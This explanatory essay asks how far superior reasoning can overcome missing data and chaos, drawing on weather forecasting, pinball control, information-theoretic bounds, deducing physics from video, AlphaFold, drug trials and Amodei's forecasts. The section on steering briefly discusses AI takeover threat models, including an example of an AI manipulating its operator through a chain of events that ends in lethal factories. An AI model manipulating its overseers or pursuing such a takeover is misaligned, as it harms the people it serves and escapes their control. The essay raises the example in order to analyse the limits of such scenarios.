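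The adjusted starting states also may not have been closer to the real atmosphere, because a false starting state can improve a forecast by cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model with a different design. Its error fell by at most 21%, at day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. Pangu-Weather was at some disadvantage because it could use only part of the adjusted data, but much of the improvement was probably still specific to GraphCast.

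In a second paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting state, again with hindsight. Across 36 starting dates, this cut the error over ten days by 76%. Adjusting only the starting state cut it by 79%, and adjusting both cut it by 80%.

In a weather forecast, the starting state is information about today, and the model does the job of reasoning by working out what follows from it. If correcting either one gives almost the same improvement, we can't tell from the improvement which was at fault.

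To separate the two, the researchers next accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The changes that passed this test cut GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the test, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 14%. So perhaps a fifth to a third of the error came from errors in the starting state, though this is uncertain because the two models may share some mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now say their results make it less certain that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit, since the procedure may have fitted the weather of those particular weeks too closely.

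Researchers also disagree about what the two-week limit applies to. GraphCast's grid points were one degree apart, about 110 km at the equator, so the experiment covered only large weather patterns. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) interprets the limit as applying to forecasts of the atmosphere's full state, with some slower patterns predictable for longer. It expects other models to show the same effect, but researchers haven't tested this yet.

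Critics can reply that GraphCast lacks the fast-growing small errors that are supposed to impose the limit, so its success is weak evidence about the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim answered in 2025 that their forecasts tracked real weather rather than a simulation, and that small errors may affect large patterns less than meteorologists assumed. Settling this would probably take a test in models that resolve the small scales. Either way, a forecaster could predict where the high-pressure systems will be a month ahead and still have no idea whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

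### Steering instead of predicting

Most critics of the AI Impacts investigation accept its mathematics but object that an agent can often get the result it wants without predicting the chaotic part of the system. Expert pinball players trap the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. The investigation itself describes this style of play. One critic claims that experts can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on. If so, the 12-bounce horizon has almost no effect on the highest possible score.

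A published reply to the investigation adds that humans have achieved a great deal in the same chaotic world, so the existence of chaos can't show that a better reasoner would achieve little. The sceptic also has to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. According to the reply, there is no good reason to believe this, and it would imply that human progress is almost over too. The argument seems right, although it leaves open how many useful regularities remain.

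AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because detailed prediction matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence is some advantage even where there is chaos.

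An agent can steer a system by damping it so that errors stop growing. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls at the slightest disturbance, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough, and the motor doesn't have to measure anything. An agent can also avoid the unpredictable part. A government that can't predict hurricanes months ahead can change its taxes and insurance rules so that fewer people build houses on the coast. A pinball player who only wants a high score could open the machine or move the ball with a magnet, both of which the simplified table leaves out.

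Frequent correction is often the most practical method. On the simplified table, a player who launches the ball and then leaves it alone needs atomic precision to control 12 bounces. If the player could instead push the ball back to within 0.1 mm of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow only to 0.5 mm before the next correction, and the player could control the ball indefinitely. Speed can therefore make up for poor prediction. Engineers apply this principle in experimental fusion reactors, where fast, fairly simple controllers hold a chaotic plasma in place.

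Some commenters argued that chaos even gives an agent more power, because a system that amplifies tiny errors also amplifies tiny pushes. Others replied that this works only if the agent stays in contact with the system. AI Impacts makes this point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust the seeding daily as new errors grow.

A simulation shows what happens when contact ends. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, used the logistic map, a formula that produces chaotic sequences of numbers:

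x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

With r at 3.7825, x jumps around irregularly. It would stay put at one value, about 0.7355, but any small deviation from that value grows. Starting at step 50 of the simulation, a controller changed r slightly whenever x came close to 0.7355, to push it back. This held x near that value for about a hundred steps. The irregular jumps returned at once when the controller switched off at step 150.

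Steering is also harder when an opponent is steering the other way. In principle, moving the pinball by the width of one atom shifts it by more than 2 cm after 12 bounces. But after nine bounces the shift is still only 0.2 mm, and an opponent with a good camera and a fast way of pushing the ball could cancel it then. The opponent wouldn't need to understand what the first push was for, so a fast controller can frustrate a much better reasoner. One commenter added that opponents can base their decisions on random numbers that the other side can't predict or influence.

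This rules out some of the more elaborate stories about AI. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI whose remark to its operator slightly changes the operator's tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No reasoner could plan such a chain from a single push. But the same page says that few people's worries depend on this kind of story, and a plan that can be checked and corrected along the way avoids the problem. Another critic argued that an AI would only have to beat people, who face the same chaos. Similarly, a pinball player with ordinary judgement, perfect timing and no need for sleep would win most tournaments.

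### The information that control requires

Replacing prediction with control doesn't remove the need for information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller can do with what it has observed. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Here X is the state of the system and p(x) is the probability of each possible state. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has an entropy of 0. A controller removes entropy when it takes a system that could be in many states and leaves it in one of a few. The mutual information I(X; C) is the number of bits by which the controller's reading, C, reduces the uncertainty about X. The bound is:

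entropy removed with a reading ≤ most entropy removable without one + I(X; C)

Each bit of information therefore lets a controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

The simplest case is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a controller that can only keep it or flip it. The controller's goal is to end with 0. If it can't read the bit, the final bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever it does. If it gets a perfect reading, it flips every 1 and always ends with 0. If the reading is right 90% of the time, the controller ends with 0 in 90% of cases, and the entropy of the final bit is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.

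| Reading | Information gained | Chance of ending with 0 | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Always right | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |

A reading that is right 90% of the time gives only about half as much information as a perfect one. In all three rows, the controller removes as much entropy as the bound allows, so a cleverer rule for keeping and flipping could not remove more.

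The result changes if the controller also has a button that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before. Pressing it would remove the full bit of entropy without the controller reading anything. The pendulum's vibrating pivot does something similar physically, bringing many different starting positions to the same upright one. The entropy that such actions remove from the system has to go into its surroundings, but an agent with strong enough actions can still manage with little information.

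In a chaotic system with no such button, the agent needs a steady supply of information. If every available action lets errors grow, entropy rises at each step when the controller can't observe the system. Touchette and Lloyd show that to hold the system in place, the controller has to gain at least as many bits per step as the chaos adds. They checked this with the logistic map, and their controller came close to the limit without beating it.

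The same reasoning applies to the simplified pinball table. Error grows fivefold with each bounce, so steering takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce, and about 28 bits over 12 bounces. Predicting all 12 bounces from the start also takes about 28 bits, because it requires atomic precision, which divides a range of 2 cm into 200 million parts. Steering and prediction need about the same total information, but a controller can collect it a little at a time with an ordinary camera.

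How well the controller reasons still matters below the limit. Suppose it wants to move an object to a central point, and its sensor's random errors are as large as the object's typical distance from that point. If the controller moves the object back by the full reading, it replaces the original displacement with the sensor's error and removes no entropy. Touchette and Lloyd show that it should scale the correction down according to how noisy the sensor is. Here it should move the object back by half the reading, which removes half a bit of entropy. That is all the information the reading contains, so a better reasoner with the same sensor and actions could remove no more.

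The bound applies to a single round of looking and acting. Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that when a controller acts repeatedly, only new information counts, so a reading that repeats an earlier one adds nothing. They also say there is still no general theory of how much a given amount of information can improve a system's performance. Even within one device, how much information helps depends on what the operator wants. For one kind of microscopic motor, the gain in power output is at most proportional to the information in each reading, while the gain in the flow of particles is at most proportional to the square root of that information.

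A controller can also remove entropy without achieving its goal. Suppose the sensor in the one-bit example is always wrong. A controller that trusts it will flip every 0 and keep every 1, so the bit always ends as 1. This removes a full bit of entropy, the most the bound allows, but the controller fails every time because the goal was 0. A better reasoner could notice the pattern and reverse the rule, provided it sometimes learns the bit's final value.

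Most of the entropy in a real situation has nothing to do with the agent's goal. A pinball player needs to know when the ball reaches the flipper but can ignore the exact path it took. One bit about which of two cities a hurricane will hit could save thousands more lives than a million bits about the shapes of its clouds. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. Their bound can show that an agent has too little information to put a whole system into a chosen state, but not how much of the system the agent needs to control.

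## Deducing physics from a few seconds of video

Reasoning may not make up for a forecaster's missing measurements, but people may also have much more information than they realise. The best-known argument for the second point is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that transmits one bit per second. After about six weeks, people have received 4.2 million bits, and the signal then stops for ten years.

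The bits turn out to form a picture of a world with different physics. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show new students only the first 32 rows of the picture and check how well their theories predict the other 224. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. The third forces a major revision of the leading theory, but the fifth looks almost exactly as the theory predicts.

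Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He argues that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be directly considering general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

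The story isn't evidence, since its author decides what the scientists work out. But one commenter in the LessWrong thread made much the same claim about real video. They thought a few minutes of almost any recording would be enough to derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too. They argued that a program that simulates relativity would take fewer than 500 lines of code, and that few programs that short would fit the video. They were willing to bet that AI models would derive something like relativity from video alone within 15 years, or by 2036.

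### A prior that favours short programs

Both versions of the argument rely on Solomonoff induction, an idealised way to learn from data. It treats every possible computer program as a theory of how the data arose. Before any data arrive, a program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), as environments do in Legg and Hutter's formula. This starting weight is called a prior. The reasoner then updates it:

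P(program | data) ∝ 2^(−L) · P(data | program)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is the probability that the program gives to the data.

Suppose one program is 1,000 bits long and another is 1,010. The shorter one starts out 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable. If the video is 2,048 times as likely under the longer program, the longer one ends up twice as probable. But if both programs predict every frame equally well, the shorter one stays 1,024 times as probable however long the video runs. The reasoner may be right to bet on the shorter one, but its preference comes entirely from the prior.

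The prior also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as data accumulate. But after only three frames, that difference could easily determine which theory ranks first.

The argument looks strong if we only count bits. The commenter estimates that relativity might take 10,000 bits to write down, while one uncompressed frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels holds about 50 million. Each new bit eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining probability, so 10,000 ideal bits could pick out one theory from 2^10,000 equally likely ones.

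The bits in a real video are much less useful, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other and most of what they show has nothing to do with gravity. A bit helps to choose between two theories only if the theories give it different probabilities. The program also has to reproduce the picture, so it has to describe the apple, the light and the camera as well as the law of gravity, and those descriptions may be far longer than the law.

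*That Alien Message* accepts that redundant or irrelevant bits carry no extra information, but objects that people hear there is a limit and assume it must be close to what humans already achieve. That objection is fair, but Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computing power, so it shows what the data could support, not what any real machine could find. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 reply, argues that a real system has to build its inferences one after another and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere.

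### What a falling apple can reveal

The most detailed reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It assumes that the reasoner has perfect mathematics and can interpret the image format. It accepts that the first few frames would teach the reasoner a lot, such as that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions. After that, each frame adds less. If twenty frames establish that the apple accelerates steadily, for example, the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

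Three frames aren't enough to show that a falling apple's acceleration is constant, unless the blur in each frame reveals its speed. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 2 cm by the third. Its three positions give two distances, and the difference between them gives one acceleration. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

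According to Newton, a planet of mass M and radius R pulls an apple of mass m at its surface with a force of GMm/R², where G is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. Dividing by m gives the apple's acceleration:

g = GM/R²

The apple's mass cancels out, but the video still supplies only one number, g, for three unknowns: G, M and R. Very different worlds would therefore produce the same fall. The table gives each unknown as a multiple of its real value.

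| Where the apple falls | G | M | R | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.8 m/s² |
| A lighter planet with stronger gravity | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.8 m/s² |
| A larger, heavier planet | 1 | 4 | 2 | 9.8 m/s² |
| A spaceship with its engine on | any | no planet | no planet | 9.8 m/s² |

A better camera would help a little. Gravity weakens with height, and measuring how quickly it weakens would reveal R. But over a fall of one metre, this weakening shifts the apple by about 0.05 micrometres, less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel if the picture is about a metre tall. Even a perfect measurement of the fall would give only the product of G and M. Separating them requires measuring the pull of an object of known mass, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798 with lead balls of about 160 kg and a delicate balance.

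Two apples in the same video wouldn't reveal that masses attract each other. In titotal's example, two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal puts the distance at about a tenth of that, apparently because of a slip in dividing the force by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The camera would record two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which on its face is evidence against the idea that masses attract.

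The reasoner could still suppose that a huge mass lies below the frame. titotal thinks a preference for simple theories would count heavily against an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. This seems hasty, because under Solomonoff's prior the program describing a large planet needn't be much longer than the one describing a small planet. Both the planet and the spaceship are reasonable guesses.

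### Having the hypothesis and believing it

titotal reads the apple passage as a claim that the reasoner would give Newton's and Einstein's theories high probability, while admitting that this isn't the only reading. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, since he says only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration. On the weakest reading his claim is true but doesn't need the apple. Solomonoff induction includes every program from the start, so the reasoner "has" general relativity before the first frame arrives.

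The claim becomes interesting if the theory gets a probability high enough to act on, which depends on the theory's length. A theory only 100 bits longer than an equally accurate rival starts at about 10⁻³⁰ of the rival's probability. Nobody has calculated the difference in length between Newton's and Einstein's theories in this setting. Some of titotal's critics argue that Einstein's equation is short for a mind as familiar with curved geometry as we are with flat geometry. titotal answers that the equation takes far more symbols than Newton's law, and that a programmer who wanted an apple to fall would use neither and just make it accelerate downwards.

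That answer confuses two kinds of simplicity, because a theory can be short to state and still be slow or awkward to compute. But it is right that "things accelerate downwards" fits the video and is shorter than either theory of gravity. Another commenter on the post replied that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain apples or grass, which depend on chemistry. A reasoner that worked out which laws permit life might favour modern physics for reasons unrelated to the fall.

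titotal had prepared for this. The apple and the grass that illustrate the post are both computer graphics, and the programs that drew them contain neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that inferred relativity from them would be wrong about where the pictures came from. Still, artists copied the shapes and shading from real apples, so even these pictures contain some indirect evidence about real physics. How much a perfect reasoner could recover from it is anyone's guess.

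### Starlight and Mercury

The commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested pictures of the night sky as a better source of evidence than apples. The commenter wrote that any such picture includes gravitational lensing, the bending of light by gravity, which people had seen before relativity but could not explain.

The history is wrong. Einstein predicted the bending, with half the correct value in 1911 and the full value in 1915, and British astronomers went looking for it during the solar eclipse of 1919. Nobody had noticed it before because it is so small. Light that passes the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. If a picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, each pixel covers

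60 × 3,600 / 1,920 ≈ 112 arcseconds

The bending is therefore about 1/64 of a pixel. If light responds to gravity as ordinary matter does, Newton's theory also predicts bending, but half as much, so the reasoner has to detect a difference of less than 1/100 of a pixel to choose between the theories. At 90 degrees from the Sun, the bending falls to about 0.004 arcseconds.

Averaging can sometimes reveal an effect smaller than a pixel. Averaging 10,000 independent measurements reduces random error a hundredfold, and a webcam takes that many frames in under six minutes. But averaging doesn't remove a distortion that the lens adds to every frame. To detect the Sun's bending of starlight, the video must also show stars close to the Sun, which its glare hides except during an eclipse, and the reasoner needs a second recording of the same stars with the Sun elsewhere. A few minutes of video could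 conceivably be enough, but only if somebody had chosen the right equipment and times to record.

Mercury's orbit was the observation that lacked an explanation. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier found that it moved 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. titotal uses this figure, but the modern value is about 43. Seen from the Sun, the excess would take about 260 years to add up to one webcam pixel.

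Even this observation could be explained without relativity. Le Verrier had correctly predicted Neptune from oddities in the orbit of Uranus, so he proposed that another unseen planet, near the Sun, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades without finding it.

### What a long recording adds

A webcam that recorded the planets for years would be much more informative than one pointed at an apple. In the late 1500s, Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets by eye, with errors of about one or two arcminutes, which is roughly the angle a webcam pixel covers. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best model missed Brahe's positions of Mars by eight arcminutes, or more than four pixels. Newton later explained the elliptical orbits that Kepler found. So if a webcam were sensitive enough to record the planets for twenty years, a perfect reasoner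 could plausibly get Newton's law of gravity from the recording, without the eighty or so years that people took after Brahe died.

Relativity is harder to deduce, but its history gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that people waste data. People had known since Galileo and Newton that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Einstein built general relativity on this fact, starting from the thought that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from a rocket's acceleration, the same ambiguity that undermines the apple test. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the necessary geometry in 1854, and Le Verrier's anomaly had been public since 1859, so a better reasoner might have found the theory several decades earlier.

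It still couldn't have skipped all the measurements. Einstein also needed his earlier work on the speed of light, which relied on equations that summarised decades of experiments with electricity and magnetism. Light travels about 10,000 km in the time between two webcam frames, so on video it appears to reach every part of a room at once. Ordinary visual effects therefore wouldn't reveal that its speed is constant, though the thread's commenter thought they would.

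*That Alien Message* does not estimate how much information people leave unused in other fields. They certainly leave some. Programs that predict protein shapes have since extracted a great deal from existing laboratory data, though people first had to run the experiments that produced those data.

### Simulating instead of experimenting

At the end of the story, the humans get access to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and do engineering in a simulation of the aliens' physics. Even these geniuses start from someone else's experiments. The commenter who gave the tall-candidate example complained that accounts of AI danger often leave experiments out. Because experiments are slow and expensive, the AI in these accounts simulates physics perfectly instead. The commenter called this question-begging, because the AI would need to know the laws that the experiments were supposed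 to discover before it could simulate them.

A simulation of the eclipse that uses Newton's theory bends the starlight by 0.87 arcseconds, and one that uses Einstein's bends it by 1.75. An astronomer can run both to learn where the theories disagree and how precise the telescope has to be, but neither run shows how much the light actually bends. Similarly, the mass of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, is an input to the standard theory of particle physics. Earlier measurements had narrowed the range, but physicists had to produce the particle in a collider to learn its mass. No simulation could have replaced the collider, because the programmer would have had to enter the mass to run it.

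Where people already know the laws, simulation can do much more. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, separates questions that lack data from questions, such as those in chess, where the rules are known but somebody still has to work through the consequences. The essay describes a neural network that learned from a top chess program's evaluations. The network played blitz at grandmaster level without looking ahead, but it remained weaker than the program, which does look ahead. Nobody has proved that a perfect shortcut that avoids looking ahead is out of reach, and a better reasoner might find shortcuts that we have missed.

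Physicists have known the basic equation for electrons since 1926, but they can't solve it exactly for most materials. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing the electrons' joint state on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of the three directions of space, would take 10^(3 × 28), or 10^84, numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, and better reasoning could produce better ones. They also need to know which impurities a particular crystal contains, and they can't derive that from the equation.

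An approximate simulation can still replace most of the laboratory work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate materials have some useful property, and a simulation correctly classifies 90% of both the useful and the useless ones. It passes 9 useful materials and 99 useless ones, so the laboratory has to test 108 instead of 1,000. If the simulation were right 99% of the time, the laboratory would have to test about 20. But somebody has to make and measure some of the materials to find out whether the figure is 90% or 99%.

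## Proteins, medicines and laboratory work

The LessWrong commenter who defended reason also used proteins as an example. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and some are already tiny motors and pumps. Companies will make a protein for anyone who sends them the DNA sequence that encodes it. The commenter concluded that people lack only a good enough theory of proteins to build nanotechnology, meaning machines at the scale of molecules.

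The sceptic replied that biologists know proteins mainly from test-tube experiments, and that this knowledge doesn't extend to the unusual families of proteins that molecular machines would need. Someone would have to measure how those proteins behave inside living cells. The defender answered that quantum mechanics governs everything a protein does, so a million people cleverer than Einstein could surely work out the theory in 1,000 years. Perhaps they could, but they would have to rely on approximations, as physicists do even for table salt, and check them against measurements.

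### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read a chain's sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape can take months or years. In November 2020, two months before the thread, a neural network called AlphaFold 2 came close to solving the problem of predicting the shape from the sequence. Its developer, Google's AI company DeepMind, had entered it in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists treat a score above about 90 as comparable to a measurement.

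This supports the defender, because earlier methods had used much the same public data far less well, which left plenty of room for improvement. DeepMind and a European laboratory later published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as people had measured. Biologists have already used these predictions to make discoveries. For example, the Innovative Genomics Institute describes how researchers combined AlphaFold 2's structures with older software to find previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes, relatives of the proteins used in gene editing.

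But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 measured shapes that laboratories had deposited in a public archive since 1971, rather than working out the shapes from quantum mechanics. It also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one needs a matching change in the other. Natural selection had in effect already tested these mutations, and biologists had sequenced the proteins that survived. AlphaFold 2 does worse on proteins with few known relatives, which are close to the unusual ones the sceptic had in mind.

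A predicted shape also leaves much of the nanotechnology problem unsolved. Proteins move, and many have parts with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, but its output is essentially a static structure. Someone who orders a new protein can't tell from that structure whether it will clump, poison the cell or provoke the immune system.

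### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) offers the most developed theory of how much faster biology could advance with better reasoning. Amodei did research in biology before heading Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He rejects both the view that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because data and society limit the speed of progress.

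He borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so its marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei asks what would run short in the same way if intelligence were plentiful, and lists five things:

- The outside world has its own speed, so cells and animals take time to grow.
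- Data may not exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have more ideas than experiments can test.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and other people's wishes rule out many plans.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

The weather forecaster and the campaigner had trouble with the middle three. In biology the speed of the world matters a great deal too, because each experiment often depends on the result of the last. For a project like that,

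total time = rounds × (thinking time per round + experiment time per round)

Suppose a team needs ten rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of growing cells.

| Team | Rounds | Thinking per round | Experiment per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Thinks instantly | 10 | 0 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Also chooses better experiments | 5 | 0 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
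| Also invents a two-day test | 5 | 0 | 2 days | 10 days |

Fast thinking alone only halves the time here. Amodei expects cases like the last row to become more common. He thinks other inputs will limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that over time it can be used to get round most of these limits, for example by replacing an experiment on animals with one on cells. He doesn't expect the limits to disappear completely.

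Amodei's forecast rests on discoveries that give biologists new ways to measure or change living things, such as genome sequencing and gene editing with CRISPR. He guesses that there is about one a year and that together they arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could raise that rate at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments must follow others and not everything works the first time.

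Amodei gives several reasons to think that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Many of the projects had little money, and many could have been done years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

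Some of that delay came from a lack of information, though. The DNA between the CRISPR repeats matches viral DNA, which was the main clue that CRISPR defends against viruses. Researchers reported the match in 2005 and could hardly have found it before someone had sequenced enough viruses. An experiment confirmed the defence in 2007, and the editing method followed in 2012. A better reasoner would probably have saved several of the 25 years, but not all of them. Repeated success is also ambiguous evidence of skill, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better students for the next.

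The arithmetic depends on the rest of biology speeding up as well. If the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). Ten years would then contain 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei thinks everything else mostly follows from the major discoveries, which seems right, but it can follow slowly. Britain approved the first CRISPR medicine in November 2023, eleven years after the editing method appeared.

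Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, Amodei kept his definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away. Besides being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, the AI he defines runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed and can direct people and laboratory equipment. If the forecast comes true, it will be evidence of how much general capability can achieve, but we'd still have to work out how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

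### A medicine from target to trial

Rentosertib is a good test of what takes time in drug development, because AI helped choose both the protein it acts on and the molecule itself. One AI system at its developer, Insilico Medicine, picked out a protein called TNIK as a target, and another designed a small molecule to block it. The company is testing the drug against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it.

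Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reports that going from the target to a molecule worth developing took about 18 months. The company has since become faster, and its *AI Meets IPF* gives an average of 13 months from the start of a project to a candidate molecule, against 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. These are the company's own figures, but even 18 months would save a meaningful amount of time.

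| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate molecule | mid-2019 to February 2021 | about 18 months |
| Safety work before the first human test | February to November 2021 | about 9 months |
| Tests in healthy volunteers, preparation for patients | November 2021 to mid-2023 | about 19 months |
| Phase 2a trial, analysis and publication | mid-2023 to June 2025 | about 24 months |
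| Preparation for phase 3 | June 2025 to September 2026 | 15 months |
| Phase 3 trial and approval, if all goes well | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

The last row uses the estimate of the trial's lead investigator, which Insilico Medicine (2026) published when the first patient took the drug. On these dates the whole process would take ten or eleven years, and the stage where AI was used most takes up about a seventh of that. If a perfect reasoner had picked the target and the molecule in an afternoon, patients would still have waited about nine years. Chemists also spent part of the first 18 months making molecules and testing them in cells and animals.

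Much of the remaining time also goes to work other than waiting for lungs to respond. The phase 2a stage lasted about two years, but patients took the drug for only 12 weeks. BiopharmaTrend reports that the trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The organisers had to find them, treat them, analyse the data and get a paper through peer review. More money, more hospitals and quicker officials could shorten some of this. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that organisers plan to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres for the phase 3 trial. Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Adding hospitals would speed up recruitment but wouldn't shorten the 52 weeks.

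The phase 3 trial has no results yet, so the best evidence on whether the drug works is still the phase 2a trial, which Xu, Ren and colleagues published in Nature Medicine as *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). The trial mainly tested safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all four groups, including placebo. The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. According to AJMC, that volume rose by 98.4 ml in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

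The groups differ by 118.7 ml, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −11 to 248 ml for the difference, so the apparent benefit could still be chance. The range is wide because the four groups had only 71 patients in total, and more thought about the same patients can't do much to narrow it.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine added an analysis of blood proteins from 42 of the patients. Six "ageing clocks", statistical models that estimate a person's biological age, all gave lower ages after treatment. Amodei hopes for reliable markers of this kind because they would let researchers test drugs against ageing without waiting decades. But researchers first have to follow people for long enough to find out whether a lower reading on a clock means a longer life.

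### How much better drugs would help

Amodei has a good argument that smarter drug design would shorten trials too. Most trials are large because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold,

patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

A trial needs about 256 people in each group if the drug's average effect is a quarter of the standard deviation between patients, but only 16 if the effect is a full standard deviation. A far smaller trial could therefore show that a much better drug works.

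Showing that the drug is safe is harder to speed up. If half of the 320 patients in the phase 3 trial take rentosertib and none of them suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be nearly 2%. That upper limit would be the same for a more effective drug, and a trial has to run for at least a year to detect a side effect that takes a year to appear. A better theory of the human body might predict the side effect beforehand, but regulators would need good reason to trust the prediction, probably a record of earlier predictions that trials had confirmed.

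The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence for both sides. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, partly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, which is very fast for a new medicine. Amodei thinks approval of such vaccines should arguably have taken about two months. But a better reasoner at Moderna could have saved at most two days of design. To save the other months, regulators would have had to accept more risk or less evidence.

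### Novices at the bench

A person can have the information for a laboratory task and still be unable to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a set of biology tasks with or without help from language models. Both groups could use the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the group with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without them.

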